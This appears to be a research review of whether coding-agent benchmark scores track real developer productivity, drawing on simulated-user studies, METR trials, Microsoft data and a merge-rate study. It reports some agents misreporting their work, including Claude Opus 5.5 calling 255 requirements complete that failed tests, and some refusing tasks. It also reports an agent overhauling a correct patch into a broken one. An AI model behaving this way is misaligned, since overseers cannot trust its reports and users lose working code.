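In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) sampled 20,000 recorded sessions from June and July 2026, of which 14,603 involved code. They also found that developers ask for a wider range of work than benchmarks cover. SWE-bench focuses heavily on debugging, while Pro leans towards new features. Slinko and colleagues applied their method to three public collections of sessions and found a different mix of tasks in each, so an error rate that fits one group of users may not fit another.

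The mix of tasks can change an overall error rate even if the agent's skill stays the same. Suppose an agent gets 40% of new features wrong, 20% of bug fixes and 10% of everything else. Those error rates are invented, but the share of each task type comes from real data.

| Type of work | Error rate (invented) | Share of SWE-Bench Pro tasks | Share of JetBrains messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 40% | 54.7% | 18.9% |
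| Bug fixes | 20% | 39.1% | 25.9% |
| Everything else | 10% | 6.2% | 55.2% |
| **Overall error rate** | | **30%** | **18%** |

If the agent instead got half of "everything else" wrong, its overall error rate would be 33% on Pro's mix and 40% on the JetBrains mix. The two mixes give the same overall rate when the error rate on "everything else" is about 35%. Pro has too few tasks of these other types to show which case is closer to the truth.

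There is a little evidence on requests to explain code. Slinko and colleagues had four models answer questions about the code in Pro's repositories, and the models got 17% to 30% wrong. But these requests were only 6% of the messages in longer sessions, and it is unclear how a program could grade a plan or a code review.

### The same task with less information

To measure the effect of a vague request, researchers have to change the request while keeping the task the same. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) did this in *RealSWE* with 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Pro. Their benchmark, RealSWE-Bench, is unrelated to Specific Labs' Real-SWE, which uses private company code.

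SWE-chat is a public collection of real sessions with coding agents. In 88% of 718 opening requests taken from it, the developer stated only the problem or the feature they wanted, sometimes with a minor extra such as a link. Only 7% of the descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were that sparse.

Kim and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 sort the contents of each benchmark description by type of information and reword them casually. For most tasks they kept only the statement of the problem. In the invented online shop, that would be "a 10 percent discount on a basket of 2,000 cents gives 1,990." Real requests usually leave out the desired behavior, which in this example is "it should give 1,800."

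Seven models attempted both versions of every task. Averaging their results gives these error rates:

| Type of change | Original description | Realistic request | Increase in points | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes (192) | 47.1% | 56.2% | 9.1 | 5.2–11.8 |
| New features (189) | 59.5% | 63.1% | 3.7 | 0.5–6.0 |
| All (381) | 53.2% | 59.6% | 6.4 | 4.0–8.0 |

Stating the desired behavior in a bug-fix request raised the resolution rate by eight percentage points. The effect is probably smaller for new features because a request for one already has to say what the software should do. For feature requests, explaining why the user wanted the change raised the rate by up to seven points. Steps for reproducing a bug and details of the user's computer made no measurable difference, and casual wording had little effect.

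Some of the extra failures may not be the agents' mistakes. The hidden tests stayed the same, so a sensible patch could fail because it lacked behavior that the shortened request no longer described. A real user could then explain what they wanted, but these agents had only one attempt.

The drop may be larger or smaller for other agents and tasks. The best of the seven models resolved only 54% of the original tasks, and stronger models might infer more from the code. Kim and colleagues also used only issues that contained every main kind of information, about a third of the original pool, so there was more information to remove than in most issues. But their shortened requests still averaged 1,417 characters, which matches SWE-chat but is far longer than the 31-word messages at JetBrains, so developers who write such short messages may see a larger drop.

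Giving an agent information in stages seems to do less harm than never giving it. Slinko and colleagues split each of 700 Pro tasks into up to three messages that together contained every original requirement. This roughly doubled the cost of the agents' work but did not consistently change the four models' resolution rates. They ran each condition only three times, so they could have missed a small effect.

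### Users who interrupt or change their minds

Developers sometimes edit the code while an agent is working on it. In *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user made a plausible edit in the part of the code that the agent was about to change. Resolution rates fell by an average of 7.7 points across nine models. In nearly two thirds of the failures, the agent never noticed that the code had changed.

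Other experiments simulate the conversation. In *SWE-DIVE*, Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu (2026) had a language model play three kinds of user: one who gives precise corrections, one who stays vague and one who changes their mind about what to build. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and fairly small model, attempted 11 Verified tasks with each user, and also from the original issue alone.

| Result (of 11 runs) | Original issue | Precise user | Vague user | Changing user |
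|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Broke at least one test that had passed | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Regressions were about twice as common with the simulated users, but 11 tasks are too few to show that the conversations caused them. The agent caused regressions on three tasks with the vague user that it didn't cause when given the original issue, and no task showed the opposite pattern. If the vague user made no difference, a split this one-sided would still occur by chance a quarter of the time.

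One of the runs shows how a conversation can turn a correct patch into a broken one. The task was to fix a function in astropy that gave wrong results for models nested inside other models. The agent's first patch changed one line:

```python
# Before
cright[-right.shape[0]:, -right.shape[1]:] = 1
# After
cright[-right.shape[0]:, -right.shape[1]:] = right
```

This fix matches the reference solution, so an ordinary benchmark would have counted it as a success. But the vague user then asked whether it handled every combination of nested models. In response, the agent rewrote much of the file, which broke 10 of the 13 tests that had passed before. The agent could not run the test suite, and the simulated user replied that the result looked fine.

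A conversation can also help. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 72 tasks. A simulated user opens with a complaint and responds to each attempt, for up to five turns on a task with one issue and eight on a task with two. The user may be clear or vague about the symptom, and may suggest a correct cause, a wrong one or none. This behavior changes during the session, following patterns taken from 20,859 real sessions with a commercial assistant.

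| Agent | Resolved within 1 turn | Within 3 turns | Within 5 turns | Within 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 62.5% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 55.6% | 77.8% | 81.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.1% | 36.1% | 51.4% | 56.9% |

GPT-6 Astra's error rate was 87.5% after one turn and 18.1% after eight. The first figure is high partly because, in 22 of the tasks, the user is meant to raise a second issue only after the agent has fixed the first. The ranking also changed as the conversations went on. However, Astra's final lead over Fable comes from just four tasks, and Fable refused some tasks.

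Wu and colleagues tested the effect of a less helpful user by running four agents on the 50 single-issue tasks twice. In one version the user was always clear and right about the cause, and in the other the user's habits changed from turn to turn. Agents scored 1 for success in the first turn, falling to 0.2 for success in the fifth, and 0 for failure. Three agents scored between 0.020 and 0.076 lower with the changing user, while Kimi K3 scored 0.042 higher. With only 50 tasks, differences this small are weak evidence about any single agent.

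*UserSWE* reruns the tests after every turn and doesn't count a task as resolved if the agent has broken something. But its main results don't list regressions separately, so they can't confirm the pattern in *SWE-DIVE*.

### Most tests pass, but few assignments are finished

In *SWE-CoWork* (Lei and colleagues, 2026), the agent works in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, all played by a language model. It receives a short handoff note and has to find the remaining requirements by asking colleagues and reading documents, chats and old changes. There are 101 assignments, each in a different real repository.

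*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the reference solutions for its assignments add an average of almost 3,000 lines in 60 files. About six colleagues hold the main requirements for each assignment, and the agent has eight hours.

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 (7.9%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 (6.9%) |
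| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 (1.0%) |

Astra's error rate is 37% when counted by fail-to-pass test (a test that should start passing once the work is done) and 92% when counted by assignment. The second figure is higher because one failed test makes an assignment incomplete, so errors compound as they did in Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests. If each assignment had six independent parts and an agent had a 63% chance of success on each part, it would complete only about 6% of its assignments (0.63^6).

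That calculation doesn't explain what happened when Lei and colleagues gave Astra all the requirements at the start and it passed almost 79% of the tests. With six independent parts, completed assignments should have risen to about 24%, but the number stayed at eight. The extra passes must have come in assignments that still failed at least one test. Suppose an agent has ten assignments with 100 tests each, and it passes every test in one assignment and 59 in each of the other nine. It passes 63% of all tests and completes 10% of the assignments. If it then passes 77 tests in each of the nine, its test score rises to 79%, but it still completes only one assignment.

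Some failed work is much closer to complete than this. *RealCLI* (2026) examined a group of runs in which agents had full instructions but failed. In 45.7% of them, the agent passed at least 90% of the checks. A developer might finish such a patch in minutes, or the missing part might be the hardest, and we can't tell which from the percentage.

Agents also complete few requests when they take over a project partway through. In *Take It From Here* (2026), six combinations of model and harness completed an average of 5.0% of 37 requests when they had the project's full history, and 2.7% when they had only the history that a filter selected as relevant. The difference is five runs out of 222, so it doesn't show that filtering does harm.

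### Does it help to let agents ask questions?

Agents often ask too few questions. In *SWE-CoWork*, Claude Opus 5.5 usually sent its first question about a piece of work to the right colleague, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that colleagues sometimes asked it to wait, and Cornelißen reports that it never followed up in 153 of 450 such cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent no messages and learned about 2% of what its colleagues knew.

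The runs with full requirements suggest how much perfect questioning could achieve, since the agent already had every answer. The share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points for both models tested this way, but neither completed more assignments. Better questions could have prevented at most 44% of the Opus test failures that the researchers could trace to a requirement, because the other 56% concerned requirements that Opus already knew.

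Agents can also communicate well and still deliver the wrong result. In *RealCLI*, 53.3% of the runs whose final files did not match the requirements passed every check on the agent's communication. In *SWE-CoWork*, 31% (255) of the 826 requirements that Opus reported as complete failed their tests.

For a small bug fix, asking "What should it do instead?" may help more. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the answer, if the user knows it, could recover most of the points lost to a sparse request. But they put that information in the original request, so they didn't test whether an agent would ask for it.

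Users can also supply missing information by giving feedback after an attempt. The user in *UserSWE* answers direct questions and otherwise points out a problem with the latest version, so the large gains over eight turns come from both answers and corrections. Shi and colleagues gave agents written feedback on their work for 129 reconstructed requests and let them revise it. Average scores rose by ten percentage points across 19 combinations of model and harness. The feedback was based on the same criteria used to grade the revisions, so an ordinary user's comments would probably help less.

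None of these experiments compared the same agent on the same tasks with and without being allowed to ask questions. They show that missing information causes errors and that supplying it helps, but they don't measure how many errors an agent prevents by asking.

### How well do simulated users stand in for real ones?

Simulated users make these experiments repeatable, but they may be more or less helpful than real developers. The simulated user in *UserSWE* chooses what to mention partly based on the results of the hidden tests. A real developer would have to notice the fault first, so the rise to 82% may overstate what a conversation normally achieves. By contrast, the vague user in *SWE-DIVE* accepted the astropy rewrite that broke ten tests, even though it had the reference solution and could see the agent's changes.

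Real developers may also be less vague than some simulations assume. Wu and colleagues studied how developers began 13,530 real sessions that led to code changes. In 53%, the developer described the symptom clearly and suggested no cause, and in another 19%, the developer described it clearly and was right about the cause. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that most requests are sparse, because a developer can describe a fault exactly without saying what should happen instead.

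The simulator's rules don't fully control what it does. In *UserSWE*, one model writes the verdict and the user's next message, and a second model checks them. The second model rewrote 40.9% of these decisions, in some cases because the message broke the rules for what the user could say. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 62.4% of Claude Opus 5's decisions, while Claude Opus 5 rewrote 25.4% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The choice of model therefore affects the test, either because the checkers had different standards or because one model wrote worse decisions.

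*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) compared simulated users directly with real people. Sixteen users of coding agents each supplied a recorded session, and the researchers used it to build a simulation of that person. The users then judged their simulations' replies, marking 49% as "Sounds like me", 38% as "Partly" and 13% as "Not like me". Five found the simulation wordier or more formal than they were, which may not matter much because style had little effect on the results in *RealSWE*. Three found that it kept insisting on a point they would have dropped. That could matter more, because an agent might respond by making extra changes or fixing a fault that the real user would have let pass.

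## Do higher benchmark scores mean more finished work?

Companies pay for coding agents to get finished work, but a higher benchmark score may not bring more of it. Most field studies test only whether using an agent helps. Even if it does, developers might get no more done after switching to a higher-scoring model.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

METR ran the best-known randomized trial in early 2025, with tools that are now long out of date. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

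Each developer listed bugs and features they wanted to work on anyway, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so they couldn't seem more productive with AI by splitting the same work into more pull requests.

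| Estimate | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

The developers were slower with AI but believed it had sped them up. The extra time didn't noticeably improve the code, since pull requests written with and without AI were of similar quality and needed about as much work after review.

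Developers spent part of the time dealing with the AI's mistakes. They accepted fewer than 44% of its outputs, and most said they had made major changes to clean up its code. In screen recordings, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleanup. Without those 11 minutes it would still take 108, so this work doesn't explain the whole slowdown. Developers also spent time writing prompts and were idle more often.

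An error rate for submitted patches would miss this cost, because the developers had already fixed or thrown away the bad code.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well, and AI might have helped a lot in a small new project or in unfamiliar code.

### What METR has found since

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In METR's February 2026 update, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the real gain is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay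 from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

Keeping a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take two hours each with AI and 20 hours each without it. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 20. If the developer leaves the last two tasks out of the trial, the measured effect is zero.

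*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looks for signs of this in METR's data. It estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. That fits METR's explanation, but the data don't include tasks that nobody submitted.

METR calls the new results "only very weak evidence" for how much AI's effect has grown, and is changing its methods. Its options include shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, giving everyone the same fixed tasks, and having each developer work either always or never with AI. It has also turned to surveys, and in one from May 2026 the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of respondents' work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly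 because they remembered how wrong developers' estimates were in the first trial.

### More merged pull requests at Microsoft

Microsoft's rollout of two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, offers a much larger sample. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied engineers who started using either tool in early January 2026. To estimate what these adopters would have merged without the tools, the researchers compared them with colleagues who never tried either one. They fitted a statistical model to how the two groups' output had moved together over the previous 461 days, then used it to predict the adopters' output for the next 115 days.

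The adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. When Murphy-Hill and colleagues pretended that the rollout had happened in October 2025, they found no effect (−1.1%), so the adopters were not already merging more than predicted before the real rollout.

The adopters chose to use the tools, and some may have started because they had a lot of coding ahead of them. A second analysis compares different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used a tool on three days than in weeks without it, and 50% more when they used it on five or more. But an engineer who spends half a week on vacation or in meetings will use the tool less and merge less, so these figures don't show how much of the increase the tool caused.

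Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding a command-line agent to older AI tools, whereas METR compared AI with no AI. Microsoft also counted pull requests instead of timing fixed tasks, and engineers can raise that count by making each pull request smaller. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

The study doesn't measure quality. If the share of faulty changes stayed the same, 24% more merged pull requests would mean 24% more faulty ones. The share could rise if people check changes less, as they did at the 802-developer company He and colleagues studied.

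Repairing an agent's mistakes may take less of a developer's time now than it did in METR's first trial. One senior Microsoft engineer reported that a coding assignment often needed five to ten clarifying prompts and several more about errors, with each round taking 10 to 15 minutes. That adds up to at least 50 minutes of waiting, which the engineer spent in meetings or reviewing other work. Overlapping work like this is also one reason METR no longer trusts its measurements of time per task.

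### Much more code, slightly more releases

Merged code still has to reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and used Microsoft's records to see when each developer adopted each kind of AI tool. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year could have been using it privately.

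The table shows the estimated combined effect of adopting code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work on their own.

| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

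Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still have to do: reviewing the code, combining it and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, meaning extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows.

A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1. If the two have equal weight (an invented assumption), finished output is

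*Y* = (½*X*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3).

The exponent of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. With human effort unchanged, doubling the code raises finished output by 21%. Multiplying the code by 17 raises output by 26%, and no amount of extra code can raise it by more than that.

Releases are a rough measure of finished work, because one release can contain any number of changes. A project that publishes a new version every month may keep to that schedule however fast its developers write code, so the 30% could be too low. But app stores show a similar pattern. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, while total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four marketplaces studied. The new apps may be worse, or people may simply not have found them yet.

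AI developers still depend on human work. According to Decrypt's account of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the lab had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The 88% isn't an error rate, since a person may step in when the agent makes a mistake or when only that person knows what the change is for.

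DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since sounded more positive. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This general remark from an interview doesn't show how many changes now go through without human help.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

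None of these studies isolates the effect of a higher-scoring model. Researchers would need to compare the same people doing similar work with different models, after a switch made for reasons unrelated to the work. A US export control directive created those conditions in June 2026, when it cut off access to Claude Fable 5 three days after the model's release. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with Fable's 80.0%.

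In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua compared 297 Fable users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. The data came from public pull requests whose descriptions credit Claude, and the main outcome was the share merged within seven days.

| Period | Dates in 2026 | Fable users' pull requests that named Fable |
|---|---|---|
| P0: before release | May 26 – June 9 | – |
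| P1: available | June 9 – 12 | 82.3% |
| P2: suspended | June 15 – 30 | 0.9% |
| P3: restored | July 2 – 15 | 26.9% |

Hua used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a comparison group, because a holiday or a GitHub outage could also affect merge rates. Suppose the Fable users' merge rate fell from 94% to 91% when they lost access, while the other developers' rate fell from 93% to 92%. The estimated effect of losing Fable would be a drop of two percentage points, the three-point drop among Fable users minus the one-point drop among the others. This estimate is correct only if both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount had the Fable users kept access.

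The full equation does this for every pull request at once:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β₀P0ᵢₜ + β₁P1ᵢₜ + β₃P3ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

- Yᵢₜ is 1 if a pull request that developer *i* opened on day *t* was merged within seven days, and 0 otherwise.
- αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between developers, such as how demanding their projects are.
- γₜ accounts for anything that affected all developers on the same day.
- P0, P1 and P3 equal 1 for Fable users' pull requests in those periods and 0 otherwise. The suspension, P2, is the baseline.
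- εᵢₜ is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

The effect of access is the average of the coefficients for the two periods with Fable, (β₁ + β₃) / 2. As a check, β₀ should be near zero, because nobody had Fable before its release or during the suspension.

Hua estimates that access to Fable raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect could be zero. The check gave −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is also compatible with zero but larger in size than the estimated effect. Developers with access didn't use Fable for everything. For pull requests that did use it, Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0).

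Hua also examined five ordinary upgrades, comparing the same developers' pull requests in the week before each release and the week after.

| Upgrade | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro (points) | Change in seven-day merge rate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 | −4.1 | −9.7 to +1.6 |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | −0.1 | −1.9 to +1.6 |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | −0.8 | −2.3 to +0.7 |
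| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | −1.7 | −5.9 to +2.6 |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | −3.5 | −7.8 to +0.9 |
| All five combined | – | −0.9 | −1.9 to +0.2 |

The newer models probably didn't lower merge rates. Developers who kept their old model also had slightly lower rates after most releases, and a fault in Claude Code affected the week after Opus 4.7 came out.

### Could the merge rate have shown an improvement?

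During the suspension, projects merged about 92% of the Fable users' pull requests within a week, so the merge rate could rise by only about eight points. If the true effect were at the upper end of the main interval, 4.3 points, Fable would have prevented about half of the remaining failures. At the upper end for pull requests that used Fable, 8.0 points, it would have prevented nearly all of them. Data from the suspension alone therefore can't rule out a large improvement.

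Data from the upgrades put a tighter limit on the possible gain. Before the upgrades, developers merged about 95% of their pull requests within a week. Even after adjusting for developers who didn't switch, the upper end of the interval is a gain of 0.9 percentage points, less than a fifth of the roughly 5% that weren't merged in that time.

But merging is weak evidence of quality in this sample. Of the 2,019 pull requests that Hua checked, 95% were merged by their own authors, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The typical wait before a merge was under half an hour. METR's maintainers, who judged other people's patches, turned down many that passed the tests. Authors judging their own work may be less strict, or may fix problems before they open the pull request.

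Automated checks are a better test because they don't depend on the author's opinion and their pass rate had more room to improve. Among pull requests that ran them, 19% had at least one failure. After the upgrades, that share changed by +0.3 percentage points (−1.4 to +2.0). This is the study's strongest sign that higher scores did not mean fewer errors in everyday work, though projects' checks miss many of the mistakes agents make.

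A better model could also save time without changing the merge rate. Suppose a developer spends 20 minutes instructing an agent and checking its patch, and redoes the task by hand in 60 minutes if the patch is wrong. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the average time is

20 + 60(1 − *p*) minutes.

If the probabilities are the two models' scores on Pro, that comes to 38.5 minutes with Opus 4.8 and 32 minutes with Fable. The merge rate is 100% with either model because the developer merges a good patch every time.

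If developers used all the saved time for similar tasks, they would merge about 20% more pull requests a week. Hua found an increase of 2.4% after upgrades, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. A time saving that large therefore looks unlikely, unless developers spent the time on something else. A smaller saving is quite possible. In an experiment by Merali that Hua cites, a year of model progress cut the time for assigned consulting, data and management tasks by about 8%. That would allow about 9% more tasks, which is within Hua's interval, and the upgrades Hua studied were typically less than a year apart, so the expected gain would be smaller.

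Hua favors the explanation that developers mostly give agents work the older model could already do. If Opus 4.8 succeeds on 97% of a developer's requests, a model that solves many more hard problems can improve results on only the remaining 3%. Hua cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, more than half of whom said they could fully hand off only 0% to 20% of their work. The pull request descriptions also gave no sign that developers chose harder tasks after an upgrade. But the study covers only one week after each release, and people may need longer to learn what a new model can do.

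There is some evidence that the amount of finished work grows over time. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each merged change in OpenAI's public Codex repository. By these estimates, a small but growing share of contributors' days produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. A count of merged pull requests would miss this growth if each pull request became larger. However, the estimates come from AI models, and OpenAI's engineers are unlikely to be typical users.

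Demirer and colleagues also found that the effects of AI tools on developers' activity changed around major model launches. This suggests that better models lead to more coding, although the study's results for releases show that little of that increase may reach users.

Hua's sample is limited because only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. The suspension analysis covers about 7% of the Fable users' pull requests. The study also can't show whether a stronger model helps more when someone other than the author decides what to merge.

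Public merge rates can't settle which model is better unless they are adjusted for developer and repository. When Hua pooled pull requests from seven days in July and August, projects had merged 91.7% of those that named Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5. A leaderboard based on these rates would have ranked Opus first, even though it has the lower benchmark scores. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same repository, Opus's lead shrank to 0.9 points, with an interval from 3.5 points ahead to 1.7 points behind.
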